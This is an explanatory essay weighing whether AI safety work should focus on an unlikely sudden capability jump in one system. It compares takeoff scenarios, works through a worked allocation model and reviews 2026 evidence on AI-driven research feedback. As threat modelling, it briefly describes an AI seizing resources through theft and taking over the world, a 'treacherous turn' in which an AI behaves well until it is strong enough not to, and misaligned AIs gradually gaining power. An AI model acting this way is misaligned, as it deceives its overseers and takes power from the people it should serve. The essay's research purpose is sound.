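# Should AI safety work concentrate on a sudden capability jump in one system, even if it is unlikely?

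## The sudden single-system scenario and the choice it poses

AI safety research tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence under control and directed at aims people endorse. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to choose which future to prepare for. In one scenario, which dates from the field's early days, a small group builds a single AI system that abruptly surpasses everything else in the world, including rival systems. In another, the transition to advanced AI lasts years or decades and involves many companies and governments. Some researchers think the gradual transition is more likely but have still argued for preparing for the sudden jump first.

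The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing critic, finds this division of effort odd. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he objected that so many people who care about the long-term future had made this scenario their default, though he had no objection to groups studying improbable scenarios on proportionately small budgets. His objection rests on the natural rule that effort should follow probability, and anyone who deliberately breaks that rule needs a reason. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord gave the usual reason in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014). They argued that a gradual transition would attract far more safety work later on, so work done today adds more if the jump is sudden.

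### How one project outgrows the world

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A sudden single-system jump, which many writers call "foom", is a takeoff in which one initially small AI project outgrows the rest of the world within hours to months. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but in 2017 he wrote one of the clearest descriptions of it.

The scenario begins with one AI system and the small team that supports it, whose resources and abilities are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a large innovation in the system's architecture, or basic design, and performance rises steeply. The team and its improved system can then search for innovations much more effectively, and they quickly find several more. Everyone else, including competing AI teams, improves far less over the same period. Once the team has built all its discoveries into the system,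 it outperforms the rest of the world combined at one or more key tasks. Hanson suggested that the key task might be theft, which means taking resources from others while stopping them from taking those resources back, or innovation, which means improving its own abilities across a wide range of mental work. Either would let the system rapidly expand what it controls until it held more power than the rest of the world economy combined. Hanson compared this advantage to that of the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team had also been able to use it to take over the world.

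A sudden jump could also happen without a string of discoveries. Hanson allowed that a system might cross some natural threshold of size, beyond which its capabilities are out of all proportion to its size. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who does expect a sudden local jump, describes a simpler version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), in which the AI need not redesign itself. He thinks someone will eventually discover a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will then take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system of this kind.

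Believing in foom therefore requires believing that one small team will become better at improving its system than all other teams combined. A person can reject that claim and still expect AI to surpass people soon, and expect an economy full of such AI to grow much faster than today's.

If that claim holds, a good outcome would depend largely on the system's initial design, and somebody would have to work out a safe design beforehand. Companies and governments are already stronger than any individual, but Hanson pointed out that law, competition, social norms and politics keep most of them in check most of the time. None of these would restrain a system stronger than everyone who might enforce them.

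### Speed, discontinuity and concentration

In the foom story, the jump in capability happens quickly, breaks with earlier trends and produces a single winner. People often argue about one of these features while thinking of another.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, defined takeoff speed by how long the takeoff lasts. He counted minutes, hours or days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined it by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, by the estimate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be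 an unprecedented upheaval. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects that "slow" leads listeners to conclude that powerful AI is far off, although a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner because AI starts to speed up AI research earlier.

A discontinuity is a step in capability far larger than the earlier trend predicted. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old pace. If a test score had been rising by two points a year and a new system added thirty, the discontinuity would be fifteen years. Progress can be fast without a discontinuity. Early guns were worse than crossbows in some respects, and then came the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. Improvement sped up greatly during the industrial revolution, but *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes the overall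 course as roughly continuous.

Whether progress looks sudden depends on how it is measured. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* includes a thought experiment in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, its makers publish in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. IQ grows by the same factor in both years, but people living through the second would hardly call it gradual.

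Concentration, the degree to which one project, company or country holds the new capability, can be low even when progress is very fast. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI takes over improving software, designing chips and building the factories that make them. Progress might start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, since a new chip factory takes years to build, and later accelerate until its doubling time was months or less. This acceleration would involve mines, power plants, construction firms and chip makers in many countries, and the authors expect it to spread power widely. They contrast it with an explosion in software alone, where the wait between rounds of improvement is mainly the three months or so it takes to train a new model. That version could leave one country, or even one company,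 far ahead.

Concentration does not require a discontinuity either. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogies to argue that one project might gain a dominating lead without a sudden jump in capability. It is also conceivable that a large discontinuity would produce no single winner, for example if every laboratory could copy the breakthrough within days.

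These properties have different consequences for someone deciding what to work on. A short takeoff leaves little time to react. A discontinuity removes the warning that might have brought people in earlier. Concentration disables outside checks and makes the outcome depend on one design. The argument from later help depends much more on lost time and lost warning than on concentration, because it requires only that the help come too late, and it hardly matters whether one system or fifty has pulled ahead by then. Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined their fast case by duration alone, as months, weeks or days between near-human AI and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas.

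### What a gradual takeoff brings

A gradual takeoff lasts years or decades, usually with many competing systems and visible warning. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected several benefits from the extra time. Safety researchers today do not know what form advanced AI will take, so they may be solving the wrong problem. In a gradual takeoff they could study something close to the real threat and adjust, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread well beyond specialists. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined public support at least as large as the response to climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before, though they offered no data for this guess. Some of this work could also build on earlier results, which is hard when many researchers are working at once in a hurry.

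Competitors would also have time to catch up, and commercial developers would probably license copies of their systems for many uses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether a world with several powerful systems is better overall, but they thought such a world was more likely to preserve something like the existing balance of power, at least for a while. They also thought it was less vulnerable to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well.

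A gradual takeoff would also be risky. Christiano fears one in which AI systems with aims slightly at odds with human interests gain more and more power, with no single dramatic moment. Nobody would be in charge, and the outcome would depend on bargaining and rivalry among governments and firms. A team alone with the first superintelligence could at least carry out a good plan if it had one. Conditions would also keep changing during a gradual takeoff, and *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* warns that policies and institutions people set up today might be irrelevant by the time they are needed.

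Many current forecasts fall between the two scenarios. In Tom Davidson's model, for example, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. That is gradual in duration, but three or four years may not be enough for governments to notice, hire people and get useful work out of them.

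### From the 2008 debate to the gradualist turn

The argument took shape in late 2008, when Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated foom in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected the posts, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky expected an AI that rewrites its own algorithms either to run out of improvements quickly or to improve explosively. Hanson expected many projects to advance side by side, but he also thought change could be fast, and has argued that AI could make the world economy double within months. The two men disagreed largely about how concentrated progress would be.

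When Cotton-Barratt and Ord published their short post in mid-August 2014, both the sudden and the gradual picture had adherents. They noted that the safety community had already concentrated on fast takeoffs, and they approved. Opinion then shifted toward the gradual picture. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a continuous acceleration was more likely, since someone usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the full version. He and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2021 without resolving much, and Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. By 2025 Byrnes was writing as one of a small minority, and he reported that most of his colleagues regarded foom as extremely unlikely or already refuted. His report is one dissenter's impression rather than a survey, but it fits the direction of the published work.

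The puzzle has become harder over time. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote, many researchers were preparing for a sudden jump. Most of the field now gives that scenario little weight, so a researcher who prepares for it may find that very few others are working on the problem.

### What a researcher can choose to do

One option is scenario-specific work, whose value depends mostly on one scenario coming about. Byrnes's work on brain-like AI is an example. He wants a plan for making such AI safe before anyone knows how to build it, because he thinks there will be almost no time afterwards. If today's language models lead to superintelligence instead, much of that effort will probably have gone into the wrong kind of AI.

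Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, may be useful across scenarios. A commenter on *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, who disclosed doing such research for a living, ranked it as a top priority both for a fast takeoff with one system and for a slow takeoff with many. The claim is plausible for methods that carry over from one kind of AI to another, but weaker for methods that depend on years of testing on real systems.

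The remaining option is capacity building, which means gaining skills, reputation, contacts, people or money to use later. A graduate might take a junior post in a technology ministry, learn how officials write rules for AI, and have some standing there when a serious decision comes up. This suits people who expect a gradual takeoff with many chances to influence governments and companies. If takeoff lasts only a few weeks, the graduate may never get to use that knowledge or standing.

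Comparing these options requires a few terms. The leverage of a piece of work is how much good each unit of it does if a given scenario comes about. Its marginal value is the good done by one more unit, given all the work others do or will do. Other people's work matters because of diminishing returns, which means that each further unit of work on a problem achieves less than the one before. The thousandth researcher, for example, usually adds less than the tenth. To condition on a scenario is to plan as if it were certain to happen, without believing that it is. A portfolio is how a person, funder or field divides effort among scenarios and kinds of work.

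The options do not always compete. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* ends with the advice to prepare for both kinds of takeoff, and to worry about which is more likely only in the few cases where there are real trade-offs. Its reason is that the field lacks ideas more than it lacks other resources. A funder with money to spare and few good proposals can follow that advice fairly easily, but a single researcher who has to pick next year's project can't prepare for both.

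## Why the less likely scenario may deserve more work

The argument for preparing first for a sudden jump starts from Cotton-Barratt and Ord's guess that a gradual takeoff would multiply the amount of safety work, perhaps hundreds of times over. But if takeoff lasts only a few weeks, most of the safety work anyone ever does will have been done before it begins.

The next premise is that research has diminishing returns. Researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first, and in a gradual takeoff, one of thousands of later researchers will probably think of a good idea that everyone misses today. Work done now therefore adds little in a gradual takeoff, but it may add a lot in a sudden one. For the same reason, someone with a flat beside a fire station and a cabin deep in the woods might keep their only extinguisher in the cabin, even if the flat is more likely to catch fire.

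Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that the field should generally aim its safety research at fast takeoffs. They described this as a hedge, which does not depend on a fast takeoff being likely. They granted that doing research in sequence has some advantages over doing it in parallel, but expected the large quantity of later work to outweigh them. Their conclusion covers only direct technical work. They warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a broader strategy, because strategic choices can change how likely one is.

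Bostrom reasoned similarly in *Superintelligence*. Brian Tomasik quotes two passages from the book in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (begun in 2014, last updated in 2019). In one, Bostrom expected most preparations for a slow takeoff to become obsolete, because better solutions would become apparent once it was under way. In the other, he reasoned that activists have more influence if governments underestimate AI until late, so activists may want to plan mainly for that case even if they think early government control is more probable.

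Tomasik, whose main concern is preventing suffering, accepts the premise about later help but disputes the conclusion. Writing mostly in May 2014, he did not rate the value of early AI work as astronomical, partly because he thought society would "pick up the slack" as the topic became prominent. In a February 2015 update, he noted that the publicity had arrived far sooner than he had imagined, after Bostrom's book came out and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates spoke about AI risk.

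That episode supports the guess that attention will come, but it also complicates the argument, which depends on a large difference between the help available in the two kinds of takeoff. A book had been enough to start the discussion by early 2015, before any powerful AI had appeared. People who join the field before takeoff can help whichever kind follows, so early publicity may narrow the difference.

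### Probability, gain and worth

The value of a unit of work on a scenario is the scenario's probability, multiplied by how much the work raises the chance of success in that scenario, multiplied by the value of that success. Leverage is the product of the last two factors.

Suppose one more research team would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points in a sudden jump, but by only 0.005 points in a gradual takeoff, where thousands of other teams will be at work. If a sudden jump has a probability of 10%, a gradual takeoff has a probability of 90%, and success is worth the same either way, the team's expected contribution is 0.01 points from working on the sudden jump and 0.0045 points from working on the gradual takeoff. The team should therefore work on the sudden jump, even though it probably won't happen.

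The same arithmetic gives a break-even point. If the probability of a sudden jump is 10%, a gradual takeoff is nine times as likely, so work on the sudden jump needs more than nine times the leverage. At 5% it needs more than 19 times, and at 1% more than 99 times. Knowing that leverage is higher in the sudden case is therefore not enough to choose between them without a rough estimate of how much higher.

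The value of success may differ between the scenarios, which is easy to overlook. One point Tomasik lists in favour of fast takeoffs is that they are more likely to produce a single dominant power, which might avert a disastrous conflict among AIs. Others would see that concentration of power as a drawback. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note about how soon advanced AI will arrive, makes the related point that the value of improving the longer-term future depends on the chance that people avoid an AI takeover.

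### A worked example

A small model shows how these quantities could determine a division of effort. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Let B be the work the field can do today. Later, people will do a further amount F if the jump is sudden, or S if takeoff is gradual. The probability of a sudden jump is p. The field must choose x, the part of B that it spends on the sudden case. Total work on the problem will then be F + x if the jump is sudden and S + B − x if takeoff is gradual. The field chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

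p ln(F + x) + (1 − p) ln(S + B − x)

The natural logarithm, ln, is a simple way to represent diminishing returns. Each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, whether the total effort goes from 5 to 10 or from 100 to 200. One more unit of effort is worth about 1 divided by the total effort so far.

At the best split, the field gains nothing by moving a little work from one scenario to the other, so the next unit must be worth the same in both:

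p / (F + x) = (1 − p) / (S + B − x)

Solving for x gives:

x = p(S + B + F) − F

If the result is negative, the sudden case gets nothing, and if it exceeds B, the sudden case gets everything.

Now let B be 10, F be 5 and S be 100. If the probability of a sudden jump is below about 4.3%, all ten units should go to the gradual case. The sudden case should get 0.75 units at 5%, 6.5 units at 10%, and all ten above about 13%.

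A 10% scenario can deserve most of the effort if it would otherwise get little work. Suppose the field starts by dedicating nothing to the sudden case, so that total work would be 5 units in a sudden jump and 110 in a gradual takeoff. Moving one unit to the sudden case adds a fifth to the first total and takes less than a hundredth from the second, so the unit does about 22 times as much good in the sudden case. The gradual case is only nine times as likely, so the move is worthwhile. Each further unit adds proportionately less. After 6.5 units have moved, the totals are 11.5 and 103.5. The second is now nine times the first, which matches the odds, so moving more work would no longer help.

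The ratio of those two totals is one to nine, the same as the odds of a sudden jump. Hanson's rule that effort should follow probability therefore holds in this model, but it applies to all the work ever done on each scenario. Today's researchers can foresee that later researchers will do plenty of work on the gradual case and very little on the sudden one, so they make up the shortfall by working on the sudden case now.

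The result is sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Sudden case gets some work above | Sudden case gets all ten units above | Units for the sudden case at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4.3% | 13.0% | 6.5 |
| Later gradual effort is 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.74% | 10 |
| Later gradual effort is 20 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 0 |
| Later sudden effort is 50 | 31.3% | 37.5% | 0 |
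| Success in the sudden case is worth half as much | 8.3% | 23.1% | 1.1 |

A later effort of 2,000 is 200 times today's, which is roughly what Cotton-Barratt and Ord guessed. Taken literally, their guess would justify spending everything on a scenario with a probability of 1%. If the later effort is only twice today's, even a scenario with a probability of 10% would get no spending.

The amount of later work in the sudden case matters just as much, although people discuss it less. If it rises from 5 units to 50, there is no longer a reason to do early work on the sudden case at a probability of 10%. This could happen if AI safety grew into a large field before anyone knew which kind of takeoff was coming, provided that much of its work was useful in a sudden jump. Ten years of research on today's language models would add little to that total if the jump came from a very different kind of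 AI. Early work on the sudden case could turn out to be irrelevant for the same reason, but the model leaves this out because it treats a unit of early work as equal to a unit of later work.

The model also divides up the whole field's work, so an individual has to consider what others are already doing. If the field has already put all ten units into the sudden case, the next unit does about a third more good in the gradual case than in the sudden one, even with the original numbers. In 2014, when much of the field was preparing for fast takeoffs, a researcher could have accepted the whole argument and still had good reason to work on something else.

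### When a little work may be no better than none

The logarithm assumes a particular rate of diminishing returns, and other rates give different answers. If value grows with the square root of effort, four times the work achieves twice as much. A unit added to a total of 5 is then worth about 4.7 times as much as a unit added to 110, compared with 22 times under the logarithm. With the original numbers, the sudden case would get nothing until its probability reached 17.6%. If returns did not diminish at all, it would get nothing unless it were the more likely scenario.

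Safety work might be useless below some minimum amount. A half-finished method for controlling a superintelligence, for example, may protect people no better than no method. If preparing for a sudden jump required 40 units of work and the field could do at most 15 before it happened, all of that work would be wasted, and the scenario would be a poor choice to work on even though it was important and neglected.

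A minimum can also weaken the argument for working on the gradual case. If that case required 60 units of work and later researchers were going to supply 100 anyway, today's work would add nothing either. Extra work helps only where it might raise the total to the minimum. Tomasik guessed that safe advanced AI would take at least thousands of researchers and hundreds of thousands of programmers. If that is right and applies to a sudden jump, a small field preparing for one is very unlikely to do enough.

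In February 2017, a reader commenting on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post asked whether the argument depended on how optimistic one was about making AI safe in each kind of takeoff, and linked to a curve relating work to success. Judging by the reply, the curve was steepest in the middle, meaning that the first and last units of work achieve little and the ones in between achieve a great deal. A sudden jump might leave the field stuck on the flat part at the start.

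The reply, which came the same day, was that an adjustment was appropriate but should be modest. No existing argument about the difficulty of the problem seemed very robust, so people should spread their beliefs over a wide range of difficulties. According to the reply, the curve was plausible if its horizontal axis was logarithmic, so that each step multiplied the amount of work instead of adding to it. Extra work would then probably do more good towards the left of the curve than in the middle. Someone could reasonably believe the curve had this shape on an ordinary scale only if they understood the problem very well and were justified in being confident that they did.

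Suppose success needs some minimum amount of work, but nobody knows how much. The threshold is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000 units, so it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Raising the total from 5 units to 6 then has about a 2% chance of reaching the threshold, while raising it from 110 to 111 has about a 0.1% chance. Although the threshold is sharp wherever it lies, averaging over the possibilities gives logarithmic returns again, and an extra unit is about twenty times as likely to bring success in the neglected case.

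This reply depends on giving real weight to the possibility that the problem is easy. Suppose a sudden jump is ten times as hard to survive as a gradual takeoff, so the minimum needed to survive it lies between 10 and 100,000 units. The five later units and the first five from today's field would then achieve nothing. Putting all ten of today's units into the sudden case would give a 4.4% chance of success there and lower the chance of success in a gradual takeoff by about one percentage point. If the probability of a sudden jump is 10%, this adds about 0.44 points to the overall chance of success and subtracts about 0.93. No other split of today's units does better than putting none of them into the sudden case.

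A sudden jump could well be harder to prepare for, since researchers could not test their methods on slightly weaker systems and learn from failures. Uncertainty about the difficulty therefore supports working on this scenario only if the plausible range includes problems that a small group could solve in time. People who think the sudden case is close to hopeless would need a different reason to work on it.

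### Early influence on a gradual takeoff

Tomasik called the argument for the less likely scenario reasonable but did not find it decisive. He thought a hard takeoff, his term for a sudden one, might be so improbable that it should not have the highest priority even after allowing for the extra leverage. He considered takeoffs lasting months, days or hours pretty improbable. He also thought starting early might bring important advantages in shaping how society approaches a gradual takeoff.

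The second objection is more serious, because early work in the gradual case can change what later researchers do, while the model counts it only as a small addition to a large total. Tomasik gives the example of the *Terminator* films, whose imagery still influences news coverage of AI risk decades later. Early research may determine which questions a field's researchers study and which methods newcomers learn. He also points out that someone who helps a movement grow large may contribute as much as many later researchers who work on the details. In reply to Bostrom's claim that early preparations will become obsolete, he argues that some fundamental results last. For example, computer scientists proved limits on the efficiency of important algorithms decades ago, and those limits still hold.

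Even a small effect of this kind changes the best allocation. With the original numbers and the 10% probability, if each early unit spent on the gradual case makes all later work there 1% more productive, the best allocation to the sudden case falls from 6.5 units to 1.5. If the effect is 2%, it falls to zero. At 2%, the whole of today's field, working only on the gradual case, could make later research on it a fifth more productive. That would be a considerable achievement, but founders of research fields have probably done as much.

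This also weakens the argument that a very large later effort justifies working only on the sudden case. In the simple model, if the sudden case has a 10% chance, expecting 2,000 units of later work instead of 100 moves all ten of today's units to that case. If each early unit also makes the later work 1% more productive, the sudden case gets only about six. With more later researchers, each direct contribution matters less, but early work can influence more people.

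Later help may also be badly distributed. Companies will have commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy customers, and weaker reasons to study dangers that appear only in systems they have not yet built. If 95 of the 100 later units go to those faults, but the outcome depends on the dangers, then early work on the dangers is as scarce in a gradual takeoff as work on a sudden jump, and nine times as likely to matter. A researcher who wants to work where others will not can therefore look for neglected problems within the likely scenario before turning to the unlikely one.

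Tomasik also favored starting with likely outcomes because a realistic picture of the future helps people think about international relations, governance and other technologies, whereas detailed study of an improbable scenario teaches them little about anything else. He thought it was generally more valuable to improve estimates of how likely scenarios are than to refine estimates of how much good one could do if a given scenario came about. He gave the example of medieval philosophers working out which act of devotion would have the greatest value if it succeeded. He thought they would have accomplished more by asking whether God existed. His warning is fair for a young field whose scenarios may all be wrong, but it is a stronger reason to research which scenarios are likely than to do technical work on the most likely one.

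He also doubted that people should choose between two extremes, and suggested that the best focus might be a takeoff lasting a few years. The model can produce this result. Suppose a sudden jump has a probability of 5% and later effort of 5 units, a takeoff of a few years has 35% and 30 units, and a takeoff of decades has 60% and 100 units. Of today's ten units, about 9.4 should then go to the middle case and 0.6 to the sudden jump, because the middle case is much likelier than the sudden jump and would receive much less later effort than the slow takeoff. With numbers like these, the argument from later effort still supports working mainly on a scenario other than the most likely one, but that scenario is the middle case rather than the sudden jump.

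Later in the essay, Tomasik still allowed that it could make sense to invest something in scenarios where AI takes off earlier and harder than people expect, even if they seem very unlikely, if extra safety research achieves many times more in them. He therefore agrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord on the form of the calculation but disagrees on the estimates that go into it.

He had also made his main objections in a comment under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post, where the person who replied accepted that the choice depends on relative leverage combined with the likelihood of each scenario. That person planned a more quantitative analysis, first working out which ranges of belief about these factors favour which kind of work, then gathering people's estimates and measuring how far they differ. The cut-offs in the worked example are a small attempt at the first step. They also suggest why differences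 between people's estimates would matter, since with the original numbers someone who gives a sudden jump a 4% chance should spend nothing on it, while someone who gives it 14% should spend everything.

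## How likely a sudden jump in one system is

Nobody can measure the probability of a sudden jump directly, but it is easier to judge in parts.

A sudden jump could happen in two ways. Someone might discover a far better kind of AI, raising capability in one large step. Or AI systems might take over AI research and make each advance come faster than the last, even if no single advance is much larger than the one before. In both cases, one project would also have to pull ahead of all the others and stay ahead, so the estimate depends on how likely that is as well as how likely each route is.

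### Large steps in capability

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts reported about five that it had verified. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do.) It counted only advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress, on measures that people cared about and were already trying to improve. It thought nuclear weapons were arguably very important, but not the others, which included high-temperature superconductors and rocket cars. A 2007 jump in computer chess was too small to count, at a little over five years of progress. The group had not finished its search and did not say how many technologies it had examined, so its count can't be turned into a percentage.

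AI could still be an exception. AI Impacts examined eleven reasons to expect a jump around human-level AI and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. One reason is that humans have achieved far more than their closest relatives after a short separation by evolutionary standards, which suggests that a small change in design may bring a large change in ability. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at. If it had been, chimp-sized brains that were somewhat worse at them would probably have come first. AI developers do aim at such abilities, so they should produce mediocre versions first.

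Copying can magnify a jump in capability, but it doesn't cause one. Because software is easy to copy, the owner of the first human-level AI could soon run a great many copies. Those would replace copies of a system nearly as good, just as a new audio player mostly replaces a slightly worse one.

Steady progress might also cross a threshold at which a technology suddenly becomes much more useful, as when boats improve a little each year until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts responded by imagining that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, and that current guns managed 100. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the cost would have risen too. Nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since their explosive power per kilogram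 jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump. AI Impacts said it did not know how well the evidence supports this argument in general.

Christiano makes a similar argument about competition. More chips, faster chips and more copies are obvious ways to improve an AI system, so developers will use them to make up for its other weaknesses well before it reaches human level. The first human-level system would then have few easy improvements left. This argument is persuasive for gains that many people can see and buy, but less so for a gain that depends on a new idea, because investors can't buy an idea nobody has had.

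Byrnes's June 2025 case for a sudden local takeoff depends on a brain-like learning algorithm that he expects someone to discover. Nobody knows how the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, learns, but it consists of about 100 million similar units, and a fairly small genome has to specify the whole brain. The same brain design served people on the African savannah and people building rockets. Byrnes concludes that the algorithm is powerful and fairly simple, and that today's language models, which learn mostly by imitating human text, do not have it. He concedes that people rarely overlook a breakthrough with huge profit potential for years, but he gives a few examples of when they did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

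Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because imitation makes an AI useful early, whereas a system that has to work things out for itself may look unimpressive for years. By the time such a system can do something language models can't, it is already close to superintelligence. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Bringing such a program up to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. He estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between zero and two years.

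A reader who expected a slower takeoff replied that incomplete, weaker versions of the new method would come before the complete one, giving other developers time to notice. Byrnes had tried to answer this objection in advance by arguing that a smooth takeoff would need some obstacle that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody knows much about the obstacles an undiscovered algorithm would face.

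Another reader disputed Byrnes's estimate that a human-level system could learn on a single consumer graphics card. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the card's memory. If the comparison is even roughly right, the system would need a data centre, and far fewer people could build it unnoticed.

Later events have also weakened part of Byrnes's case. He compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and he expected language models to remain research aids in the same class as a search engine. By late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz had reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the hypothesis. The proof does not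 show whether a brain-like algorithm exists. If one does, language models now look more likely to help find it, in which case the discovery would probably happen inside a large AI company.

### Feedback from AI research done by AI

In 2018 AI Impacts also doubted that AI doing AI research would cause runaway growth, because feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate. It said quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change its mind. Economists have since built such models, and the feedback has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that the share of research and development work its AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

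Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such feedback becomes self-sustaining. By this they mean that AI progress keeps getting faster even if a developer adds no more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities around the loop:

(return on research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

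Algorithmic efficiency is how far a given amount of computing goes in training an AI. The authors assume that it triples every year and that research effort has also had to triple every year to keep this up, which makes the return on research equal to 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds roughly seven points on this index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple effective research effort without any new people or chips, or add about 15% more research effort per point.

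Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and passing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's own work, which is one ingredient of research, so the true return is probably even lower.

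But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below even the average return. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold. The calculation helps show what to measure, but we can't yet tell from it whether the loop is below the threshold.

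Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, consider what happens once AI does all the research. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The outcome depends largely on r, a number that compares the growth of the AI workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

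These authors also think productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Their estimate of r also assumes full automation, and they see several possible obstacles. Experiments might need ever more computing as AI systems grow, which on the limited data available would rule out an explosion driven by software alone. Each round of improvement may have to wait for a training run, and some research tasks may be hard to automate.

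Acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI researchers learn to do one of them with almost no computing. Training then needs about half as much computing as before, but progress stalls until they improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts. They also think AI may accelerate first in work that a computer can easily check, such as coding and mathematics. A developer could then have an AI that improves its own algorithms very quickly but is no better at running a company or winning a war. Past improvements in algorithms have helped most at large scale, so a developer may gain little from a better algorithm without enough chips to use it at that scale.

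None of this rules out runaway acceleration. Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. In a July 2026 note (METR 2026), they concluded that they could not exclude an extended and rapid acceleration. They also warned that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback at all, while others use it to mean fully autonomous progress, so a company that claims to have reached it may be claiming very little.

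More recent evidence is mixed. METR later estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) treat this as a reason to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and it estimates that the real acceleration is now five months ahead of that scenario. But a doubled pace does not show that the pace will keep rising by itself. A developer could get a lasting doubling from better tools and then run into the obstacles above.

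Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November 2026, gives contrary evidence from OpenAI. He looked at the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability in the company's real research, measured by the time a person would need. Between June and October that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation from METR's benchmark had predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, so his findings and METR's estimate could both be correct. Overall, the evidence makes runaway feedback within a few years a serious possibility but far from certain.

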